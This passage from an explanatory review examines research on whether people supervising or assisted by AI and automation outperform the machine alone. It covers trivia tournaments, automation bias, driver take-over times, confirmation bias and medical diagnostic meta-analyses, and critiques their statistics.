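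Synergy was higher on average with feedback than without it, as reported above, but the estimated difference of 0.34 has a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The contrast is sharper among studies in which the AI explained itself:

| Studies with AI explanations | Effects | Synergy (95% credible interval) | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 4.0 |
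| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 17.1 |

The loss without feedback is fairly well established, but the gain with feedback is less certain because its interval includes zero. The estimated difference between the two is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Where the AI gave no explanation, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check how reliable the AI is. If they are right, the averages with and without explanations in the 2024 analysis may be similar because a benefit with feedback offsets a harm without it.

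Berger and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. The 24 effects in the first row come from only four of the ten studies with feedback. One of those four is Bansal and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, which used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Synergy may have been higher there because of that similar accuracy, not because participants saw the right answers. Berger and colleagues checked for such problems by adding each of the original moderators to the model in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 versions. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out several differences acting together.

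Berger and colleagues say they took their coding of explanations from the original data, so it is also unclear why they count 172 effects with explanations when the supplement to the 2024 paper lists 142. Putting 30 effects in the wrong group could noticeably change an estimate based on 24.

Some evidence suggests that people learn during a study. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets with results for individual cases and found that participants followed a better AI more closely over time if they had useful information to learn from. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, which gave no outcome feedback, people who saw notes about the AI's weak spots improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item on the reviews and 0.3 on the birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points over 30 items. An average over the whole session therefore understates how well people did by the end.

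Outside an experiment, feedback may be missing, as it is for parole boards, or slow to arrive. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. An organisation could still have reviewers practise on old cases with known outcomes.

### A case where people improved on their AI

In a recent experiment, people did better than they would have by always choosing the better of their AI partners' answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16 that developers had built for an open competition, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to judge them by how they played.

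In one part of the game, a team heard a question and agreed on a first guess without help. The players then saw each AI agent's answer, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer, which could be their first guess, an agent's answer or a new one. Because the researchers recorded the first guess, they could compare each team's answers to the same question before and after it saw the agents' answers. They collected 1,440 such decisions.

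| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever agent was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| Players' final answer | 81.7% |

The third row is hard to beat, because a machine could reach it only by choosing the right agent in advance. The players beat it partly because they sometimes knew the answer when both agents were wrong. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer even though their own first guess and both agents' guesses were wrong.

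The players made few harmful overrides. They abandoned a correct guess for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. They also seemed to recognize the limits of their knowledge. In about half of all cases, they had no guess or little confidence in their guess, and they almost always took an agent's answer in those cases. They resemble the invented person above who was less accurate than the AI but knew when to rely on herself.

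Players did much worse when one agent agreed with their wrong guess and the other had the right answer, failing to switch 64.5% of the time. When the agents' answers conflicted, choosing by confidence score did barely better than chance. But teams improved with practice, and the rate at which players picked the right agent when the agents disagreed rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument, since players could repeatedly see how the agents performed.

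The conditions favoured collaboration, however. The question writers looked for questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses, so the two had more to offer each other than they might in ordinary work. Also, no group reconsidered its first guess without seeing AI answers, so some of the improvement may have come from a second discussion, although that is unlikely to explain a rise of 39 points.

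The comparison with full automation is less favourable to human involvement than the table suggests. Gor and colleagues report that individual agents answered 30% to 80% of their questions correctly. An organisation automating the task would use the best agent every time, not a random choice from two. If that agent did equally well on the questions in the table, the people added about two percentage points. Newer models had also overtaken those in the tournament by the time the paper appeared, and people would need to override a more accurate agent more selectively.

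Another part of the game tested a different kind of supervision, in which an agent could answer for the team without approval and a wrong answer could lose points. Players could mute an agent for the rest of the game but couldn't correct its individual answers. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and that teams captured 79% of the possible gain. The estimate is imperfect because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly in a muted agent's place. In 73% of cases, teams muted an agent after the best moment to do so, when its wrong answers might already have lost them points.

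## What happens when people supervise automation that fails?

The trivia players who could mute an AI agent usually did so too late. Human-factors researchers have studied this kind of monitoring for decades in aircraft, control rooms and cars. Their meta-analyses cover outcomes that experiments on AI advice mostly leave out, such as how people perform after a machine breaks down and how long they need to take control.

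Few of these experiments have an AI-alone arm, so they rarely test directly whether a supervisor improves on full automation. Some compare people with an aid to people without one (C − H), and others compare supervised systems with different levels of automation. The experiments do help explain why supervisors miss errors.

### How unreliable can an aid be before people do better without it?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments on diagnostic aids, machines that judge whether something is present, such as a weapon in a bag. They estimated how often an aid must be right before it improves people's performance. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method and repeats the analysis in a different way.

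Wickens and Dixon reported using 35 comparisons from 16 studies. Each compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. All participants could see the raw information, and those with an aid knew that it made mistakes. A comparison scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if the difference wasn't significant. A few scored +2 or −2 because the study tested several levels of reliability and the result at one level was significantly further from the no-aid result than the result at another.

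Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability (the share of its outputs that were correct). The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. A less reliable aid is more likely to harm performance than to improve it. This is slightly surprising, because people could have ignored the aid and used the raw information. A bad aid can do harm only if people give it more trust or attention than it deserves.

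The scores discard a lot of information, since a large effect in a small experiment may not be significant and then counts as zero. Rein and colleagues therefore used Cohen's d, which is like Hedges' g without the small-sample correction. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained this line:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The predicted effect on performance is zero when an aid is right about 65% of the time (4.64 / 7.11). An aid that is right 80% of the time would improve performance by about 1.05 standard deviations, and one that is right 60% of the time would lower it by about 0.37.

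To see how uncertain the threshold was, they drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons, fitted a line to each and recorded where it crossed zero. The middle 95% of the crossings ran from 39% to 72%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the method treats comparisons from the same study as independent. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects, and aids with similar reliability had very different results:

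| Task | Aid's reliability | People with the aid minus people without it (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | +0.07 |
| Operating a drone | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Flying an aircraft | 60% | −2.37 to +0.37 |

All nine negative effects in the analysis came from two studies by the same research group, on similar tasks. Without those studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. Wickens and Dixon's threshold has a similar weakness, since only five of their 16 studies found any significant drop in performance. There is reasonable evidence that better aids help more, but 70% isn't a safe cut-off for a particular workplace.

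Reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues wanted to apply the threshold to a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The tool's reliability was above the interval when they counted as correct a large set of harmless pairs for which it gave no warning, and below it when they did not.

In one laboratory task in the analysis, where signals were rare, an aid was right 95% of the time even though it caught only 40% of the signals and 60% of its alarms were false. It still improved people's performance by 0.43 to 0.50. In the flying experiment, two aids were each 60% reliable. One caught every event but gave false alarms in 80% of harmless cases, and it lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 80% of events, and its effects on performance were −1.01 and +0.37. The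 flying results suggest that the kind of error matters, but the drone experiment showed no such pattern, and across all the studies neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate clearly predicted the effect.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people with a highly reliable aid do better than people alone, but worse than if they relied on it completely. Vaccaro and colleagues later found the same pattern where the AI was stronger. Below about 75% reliability, people may make the opposite mistake and keep using an aid they would do better to ignore.

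*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which people ignored a good aid too often. The aid was sensitive enough to tell signals from noise with about 93% accuracy, assuming the two are equally common and the aid favours neither. People used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's.

### When do people stop checking?

A supervisor can fail by acting on a wrong output or by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. Many researchers call both errors automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use that term only for following wrong advice. They treat missed problems as complacency, which means monitoring too little because the machine has worked well. They studied both errors the first time the automation failed, after people had repeatedly seen it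 work correctly.

Automation bias can affect experts who already have the right answer. When Friedman and colleagues tested a computerised diagnostic system in an experiment, clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled 22 studies to find out how people's checking changes with the quality of an alarm system. In all of them, people also had a second task, so checking took attention away from other work. Schuler separated responses to alarms from responses to silence, because a system's alarms can be reliable when its silence is not, and vice versa. Schuler also separated cross-checking from blind responses, in which people follow the system without looking at the evidence.

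People followed alarms and silences blindly more often as these became more reliable. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were real, blind obedience rose by about 7 points and cross-checking fell by about 5. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, blind acceptance rose by about 9 points and checking fell by about 9. Blind obedience became more common than checking when about 70% of alarms were real. For silences, this happened when near 60% were correct. The figures on checking are weak because they come from three studies of alarms and two of silences.

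Schuler concludes that people use the evidence appropriately, because they tend to check when a system's errors are likely to cost more than its advice is worth. He also presents a model by Yang (2024) in which it can be sensible to stop checking. Suppose that checking always reveals the truth. Compared with obeying an alarm blindly, the expected benefit of checking it is:

(1 − p)(V + L) − K

Suppose correctly ignoring a false alarm gains 1 point, acting on one loses 1 point, and checking takes away 0.5 points. Checking is then worthwhile only while fewer than 75% of alarms are real. If acting on a false alarm loses 99 points instead, checking remains worthwhile until 99.5% of alarms are real. People who check too little may be lazy or overtrusting, but they may also be responding sensibly to a workload that leaves little time for checking. An employer who wants more checking could give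 them more time for it.

A more accurate system may need its supervisor less and let fewer errors through, even if she checks it less often. Suppose that 70% of a system's alarms are real and its supervisor checks half of all alarms. Of 1,000 alarms, 300 are false, and she catches 150 of those and misses 150. If an upgrade raises the share of real alarms to 95% and she then checks only 10%, 50 are false, and she catches five and misses 45. The system and supervisor together are more reliable, but she now prevents very few errors. These numbers are invented, but the direction follows from Schuler's results. This is another reason to measure a reviewer's corrections again after an upgrade.

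### What does more automation cost when it breaks down?

In the experiments above, the machine made occasional mistakes but kept working. Automation can also stop altogether and leave a person to do the task by hand. In 2014, human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments to see how performance changes with the degree of automation, both while the machine works and after it breaks down. They counted a system as more automated if it took over more of a given stage of work, or also took over a later stage. For instance, a system that recommends an action is more automated than one that only analyses the situation.

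Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating differences that weren't significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. With three degrees of automation, there are three pairs to compare. If the more automated system does better in all three pairs, τ is 1. If it does better in two and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

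| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and what it is likely to do next. A pilot who hasn't noticed the aircraft's altitude because the autopilot controls it has lost some situation awareness. More automation improved people's results and probably reduced their workload while everything worked, but they had less situation awareness and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling further.

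The analysts considered the trade-off fairly conclusively confirmed, but the evidence for its second half is weaker than that. The p-values for breakdowns and situation awareness come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, they would be about 0.06 and 0.10. Also, τ measures only how consistent the direction of the effect is, so a designer can't use the average of −0.34 to estimate how much performance would fall.

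Performance after a breakdown appeared to suffer more when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people who still choose the action have to keep thinking about the situation. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure justifies little more than further investigation of the boundary.

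Average performance can hide this trade-off almost completely. Suppose more automation raises performance by 5 points when the machine works and lowers it by 40 points when the machine fails. If the machine fails in a share q of cases, the average change is 5(1 − q) − 40q, which is positive whenever q is below 11%. With one failure in 1,000 cases, the average gain is 4.96 points, almost the same as the 5 points an experiment without failures would find, even though people perform 40 points worse when they have to take over.

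Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, three used experts, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The analysts saw no sign that experts were immune, but three experiments can't establish that they aren't. None of the experiments let participants practice with failures beforehand, and such practice can change how people use automation. Researchers also had to make the machine fail within a session, while a control-room operator may go months without a breakdown. People who expect a failure probably watch more closely, so the experiments may understate the loss in real work. But trained operators with more at stake might recover better than students.

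### How quickly can a driver take over?

A self-driving car may hand control back to the driver in situations it can't manage, such as a road without lane markings. Researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies that reported 520 average take-over times. The averages they cite range from 0.87 seconds, when people had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they were given a 60-second countdown to take over.

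The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments and then combined both in one model. All three methods found that drivers took longer when:

- they were holding a device such as a phone
- they were doing another task that required looking away from the road
- the situation was less urgent
- they hadn't yet experienced a take-over in the experiment
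- the car gave no warning or only a visual one, instead of a sound or vibration

Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers who take over slowly may be able to do it faster. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds before the car reached its limit, and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Many presumably used the extra time to look around. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so.

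Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same meta-analysis, warn that individuals may take much longer than the mean and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In an invented example, take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 and follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long right tail typical of reaction times. A 7-second warning would then be more than twice the average but still too short for about 2% of drivers. In the meta-analysis, conditions with longer average times also had more variable times, so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest ones by more.

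The evidence is less clear on how well people drive once they have taken over. In the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) credits the 2019 meta-analysis with finding that longer warnings generally improve performance as well as lengthening take-over time. But Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, state that it investigated take-over time, not quality. For the finding on quality, the meta-analysis cites Radlmayr and Bengler's review of 11 studies, a much smaller body of evidence.

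Almost all of the 129 studies used driving simulators, in which nobody can get hurt and participants may expect something to happen. Drivers took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment, which suggests that such expectations matter. On a real road, the previous take-over may have been weeks ago, so averages that include repeated take-overs probably understate how long drivers take to respond to an unexpected one.

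### Does checking an answer correct it?

Drivers have seconds to respond, while someone reviewing an AI's answer to a legal question may have much longer. More time helps only if people use it to look for mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. Their two experiments used questions with two possible answers, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and the artificial language Lojban. The AI, an OpenAI language model, answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

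In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with the model. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw the AI's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI. About half of them also received a list of AI-generated research questions, which didn't improve their overall accuracy. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers.

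| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| AI answer, then online research | 73% | 75% | 73–74% |

In the first experiment, people gained 16 points from the AI but did significantly worse than the AI alone. In the second, participants did many hours of research but were about as accurate as if they had copied every answer.

The freelancers rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it and again after their research. Research made them more confident in the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that people treated support for any of the AI's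 claims as support for its conclusion. In one Lojban question, for example, the AI explained that the sentence began with the words for "at the funeral, I". A participant could confirm this and feel reassured, but both possible answers began with those words, so confirming it didn't help in choosing between them.

Another possible explanation is that the AI made its mistakes on questions where online sources are also misleading, so even unbiased research would increase people's confidence in a wrong answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to randomly assign people to do the same research with or without seeing the AI's answer first. The ten people without AI weren't part of the random assignment, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Still, two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, so people could find at least some of the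 AI's mistakes.

Heavy workload doesn't fully explain automation bias either. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that mental load worsens the bias but that the bias also occurs when people have only one task.

Showing people the case for both answers may help. In the first experiment, half of the participants read the AI's argument for each answer before their conversation. They were more accurate than the other participants on questions the AI got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

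Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly than those who had exchanged one or none. Many may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy works well while people can answer questions that the chatbot can't, but it requires no ability to find mistakes in the chatbot's reasoning, and its benefit will shrink as models become able to answer more questions.

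## What do the medical meta-analyses show?

Several medical meta-analyses find that clinicians diagnose more accurately with AI than without it. Few compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone, and in most trials that do, the AI alone is more accurate.

Some of the reviews compare clinicians with AI to clinicians without it (C − H), and others compare AI to clinicians (A − H). Neither comparison measures how much clinicians with AI gain over AI alone (C − A).

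### Do clinicians find more cancers with AI?

Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists and some other doctors looked for cancer on X-rays, CT scans or MRI scans. In most of them, the same readers saw the same scans with and without AI, usually at least a week apart so that they would forget their first answers. The AI typically marked suspicious areas or gave a probability of cancer. The researchers could pool 23 of the studies:

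| | Without AI (95% confidence interval) | With AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 66% (58 to 74) | 79% (71 to 88) |
| Specificity (share of cancer-free cases cleared) | 82% (75 to 88) | 87% (82 to 91) |

Both measures rose, so the AI seems to have helped readers tell cancers from harmless findings, not just to flag more scans.

The benefit in practice depends on how common cancer is. In the average study, about half of the cases were cancers, far more than in a screening programme. For 1,000 scans with 500 cancers, the pooled rates imply 65 more cancers found and 25 fewer false alarms. With 10 cancers in the same number of scans, they imply about one more cancer found and 50 fewer false alarms. These estimates assume that the rates stay the same, but readers may judge scans differently when they expect cancer in one of a hundred rather than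 one of two.

### How do analysts pool sensitivity and specificity?

Because a change of threshold moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, averaging each of them separately can mislead. In this invented example, three teams have the same skill, meaning that their results lie on the same ROC curve, but they use different thresholds:

| Team's threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
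|---|---|---|
| Low | 94% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 80% |
| High | 50% | 94% |

The simple averages of sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. But a team with the same skill as these three and a specificity of 75% would have a sensitivity of about 84%, so the averages understate the skill of all three teams.

Zhao and colleagues used a bivariate model, which pools the two numbers together. It first converts each proportion p into log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). It then treats the studies' true values as draws from a two-dimensional bell curve with five parameters:

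- μ₁ and μ₂, the average log-odds of sensitivity and specificity
- τ₁² and τ₂², how much each varies between studies
- ρ, the correlation between them

The model also allows for sampling error, which affects sensitivity more when a study has few cancers. If studies differ mainly in their thresholds, ρ is negative, because the studies with high sensitivity have low specificity. In the example, the log-odds of sensitivity are 2.77, 1.39 and 0, and their average, 1.39, converts back to 80%. Specificity also averages to 80%, so the pooled result is 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which is a point on the teams' curve.

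Analysts can also use the fitted model to draw a summary ROC curve. One way is to predict sensitivity at each level of specificity:

logit(sensitivity) = μ₁ + ρ(τ₁/τ₂)(logit(specificity) − μ₂)

In the example, ρ is −1 and the two variances are equal, so this curve passes through all three teams. Results from real studies scatter around a summary curve because readers vary in skill and cases in difficulty. The area under the curve describes the collection of studies rather than any one reader.

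A hospital can't use the model to choose a threshold. Only one of the studies that Zhao and colleagues pooled stated its threshold explicitly, so they caution that their averages come from an unspecified mix of thresholds.

### Is the gain in cancer imaging more than chance?

Zhao and colleagues state that the overall difference between readers with and without AI was not statistically significant, but they don't report a formal test of that difference. Such a test requires the uncertainty of the difference within each study, which only two studies provided.

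The researchers seem to have checked whether the confidence intervals overlap. The two intervals for sensitivity overlap between 71% and 74%. In the MRI studies, sensitivity rose from 71% (66 to 76) to 87% (79 to 92). Those intervals don't overlap, and the researchers call that gain significant.

Requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict, since two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors for sensitivity are about 4.1 and 4.3 points. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(4.1² + 4.3²), or 5.9 points. The gain of 13 points is 2.2 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

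But the estimates aren't independent, because they come from the same studies and mostly from the same readers and scans. A study with difficult scans will tend to have low sensitivity both with and without AI, and subtracting one from the other cancels out this shared difficulty. If the correlation between the estimates were 0.5 (an invented figure), the standard error would fall to 4.2 points and the p-value to about 0.002. For specificity, the p-value is about 0.2 if the estimates are treated as independent and about 0.09 if their correlation is 0.5. The pooled data therefore give reasonable evidence that AI raised sensitivity, but only weak evidence that it raised specificity.

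Bias is harder to rule out. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, mainly because of the order in which readers saw the scans. In a few studies, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output straight away and then revised it. A second look might have helped them even without AI. But when the researchers left out seven studies that had no gap between readings or didn't explain the order, sensitivity still rose from 61% to 74% with AI.

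The choice of readers and cases can also produce unusual results. In one study, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, which is normally a job for specialists. Their specificity rose from 48% to 96% with AI. Another study used 52 oesophageal cancers that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed. Results like these show how AI can help people at the limit of their ability, but they are weak evidence of how it affects a specialist's work on ordinary cases.

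### What did the fracture studies find?

In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (September 2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues pooled 17 studies of doctors looking for broken bones, mostly on X-rays and CT scans. Sensitivity was 73% without AI and 87% with it, and specificity was 94% and 95%. They also calculated the difference within each study and pooled those differences, which avoids the problem with overlapping intervals. By this measure, sensitivity rose by 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 17) and specificity by 2 (0 to 3).

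The average gain in sensitivity is clearly above zero, but the gain varied between studies. The reported variance (τ²) of 0.0039 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the true gain in a new, similar study could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 27 points. A hospital could reasonably expect AI to help its doctors find more fractures, but it couldn't predict how many more.

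Both reviews suggest that less experienced readers gain more. In the cancer studies, sensitivity rose from 62% to 77% for readers with under five years' experience and from 77% to 85% for those with at least ten. In the fracture studies, it rose by 21 points for junior doctors (14 to 28) and by 10 for senior ones (−2 to 23). Zhang and colleagues call the difference between juniors and seniors significant, but a simple comparison of these intervals gives a p-value of about 0.13. The pattern is plausible because juniors miss more and so have more room to improve, but the fracture data don't firmly establish it.

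Many of the fracture studies had other weaknesses. Some used equal numbers of broken and unbroken bones, which is far from the usual mix in an emergency department. In others, experts decided whether a bone was broken by agreeing on what the X-ray showed. If a hairline fracture is invisible on X-ray, a doctor who misses it is then counted as correct.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI can't fully replace clinical expertise, because junior doctors and doctors reading X-rays had lower sensitivity than others even with AI. This suggests that experience still matters when doctors use AI. But the pooled results include no AI-alone arm, so they don't show that AI alone would do worse than a doctor using it. Junior doctors might have had lower sensitivity because they rejected more of the AI's correct outputs.

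### Would doctors have made the AI's mistakes anyway?

Studies of C − H can show whether AI improves decisions overall, but they often don't show how much harm its wrong suggestions do. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to estimate that harm in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and a computer randomly selected whether to show the doctor the AI's suggestions in each one. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

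The AI also ran when doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same first diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. Without the second figure, researchers would have blamed the AI for many mistakes that doctors would have made by themselves. The 17-point difference may reflect automation bias, but it could also be chance (p = 0.09).

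The study's design probably favoured the AI, because Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and didn't let doctors look anything up, with or without the AI. Their affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Consultations took about 11% longer on average with AI.

### Is AI more accurate than clinicians?

Another group of reviews compares AI to clinicians who work without it (A − H). In Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, the analysts pooled 83 studies of generative AI making diagnoses. The AI was right 52.1% of the time on average. Only 17 of the studies also tested physicians:

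| Compared with the AI | Difference in accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 points higher (−2.3 to 22.0) |
| Non-expert physicians | 0.6 points higher (−14.5 to 15.7) |
| Expert physicians | 15.8 points higher (4.4 to 27.1) |

Only the difference between AI and experts is statistically significant. The comparison with non-experts is inconclusive, because the confidence interval allows either side to be ahead by about 15 points. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because a study used few cases or because nobody knew whether its cases were in the AI's training data. Their search ended in June 2024, and most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the results mostly describe models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

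Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies of models from the same period, with 4,762 cases. The models' accuracy in naming the main diagnosis ranged from 25% to 97.8%. Clinicians were more accurate in 20 of the 30 studies (67%, misprinted in the paper as 33.7%). This count gives a narrow win on six cases the same weight as a large win on several hundred. It also slightly favors AI, because Shan and colleagues kept only the best model when a study tested several, whereas a hospital would have to choose its model before knowing the scores.

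Reviews of AI for medical images can report much higher scores for the AI. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% (95% confidence interval 87 to 90) and a specificity of 88% (86 to 90). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated 76 sets of results from 28 studies as independent, when many must come from different algorithms tested on the same patients. The abstract gives the number of studies as both 25 and 28.

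In eight of the 28 studies, clinicians also diagnosed the same patients. But the 89% figure comes from all 28, so it measures how well the AI did, not how it compared with clinicians. Lu and colleagues write that AI exceeds what conventional imaging typically achieves, but comparing AI with typical results from other studies provides much weaker evidence than comparing it with clinicians who saw the same scans.

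### What do studies with all three arms show?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians using a language model to clinicians without one. Their meta-analysis shows how little there was to pool:

| Outcome | Studies | People with AI compared with people alone (95% confidence interval) |
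|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | Right 1.59 times as often (0.08 to 32.74) |
| Scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions | 2 | 4.88 points higher (0.65 to 9.12) |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer (−4.18 to 4.97) |

The first interval is so wide that it is almost useless. It appears to come from a t distribution with one degree of freedom, because there are only two studies. This multiplies the standard error by 12.7. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would have given an interval of about 1.0 to 2.5. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because two studies provide very little information about how much the effect varies. The second result is statistically significant, but in a new, similar study the researchers would expect a difference anywhere from −32 to 41 points.

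All three averages measure C − H. On C − A, the abstract reports only that people with AI "did not universally outperform AI-only" in studies with three arms. That would be true whether the combination outperformed AI alone in most of those studies or in none.

Wang and colleagues also report that documents improved when clinicians used AI, but that factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. In the pilot trial *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, some eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge documents from scratch and others edited drafts by a language model. The unedited drafts served as the AI-alone arm, so the trial can show what a clinician's editing contributes. Only 17 doctors completed it. Editing a draft of a discharge summary took 59 seconds less than writing one, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 151 seconds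 less to 32 seconds more.

A larger trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), gives a much clearer result on diagnosis. It gave 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France, difficult written cases with open-ended answers. One group worked without AI, while the other gave a first answer, saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

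| Arm | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 37.2% |
| Clinicians with AI | 57.5% |
| AI alone | 77.1% |

Clinicians who used the AI scored 20 points higher than those who didn't, but 20 points lower than the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone is less rigorous than the one between the two groups of clinicians, because it doesn't adjust for differences between cases or for multiple answers from the same person. Those adjustments probably wouldn't eliminate a gap this large.

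The clinicians fell short because they followed the AI too rarely. When their first answer was wrong and the AI suggested the right one, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases (48%) and still ended with a wrong answer in the other 93. The usual worry is automation bias, where people follow the AI too often.

Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong AI suggestion. But the 69 seems to cover all initially correct answers in the group, including those where the AI was also right, so the risk when a suggestion is wrong could be higher than one in 69.

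The group with AI also had a surprisingly low score before seeing any suggestions, at 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Perhaps some people put less effort into a first answer when they knew that help was coming. Measuring the AI's benefit from that group's first answers would give 32 points. Comparing the randomised groups gives 20 points and is safer.

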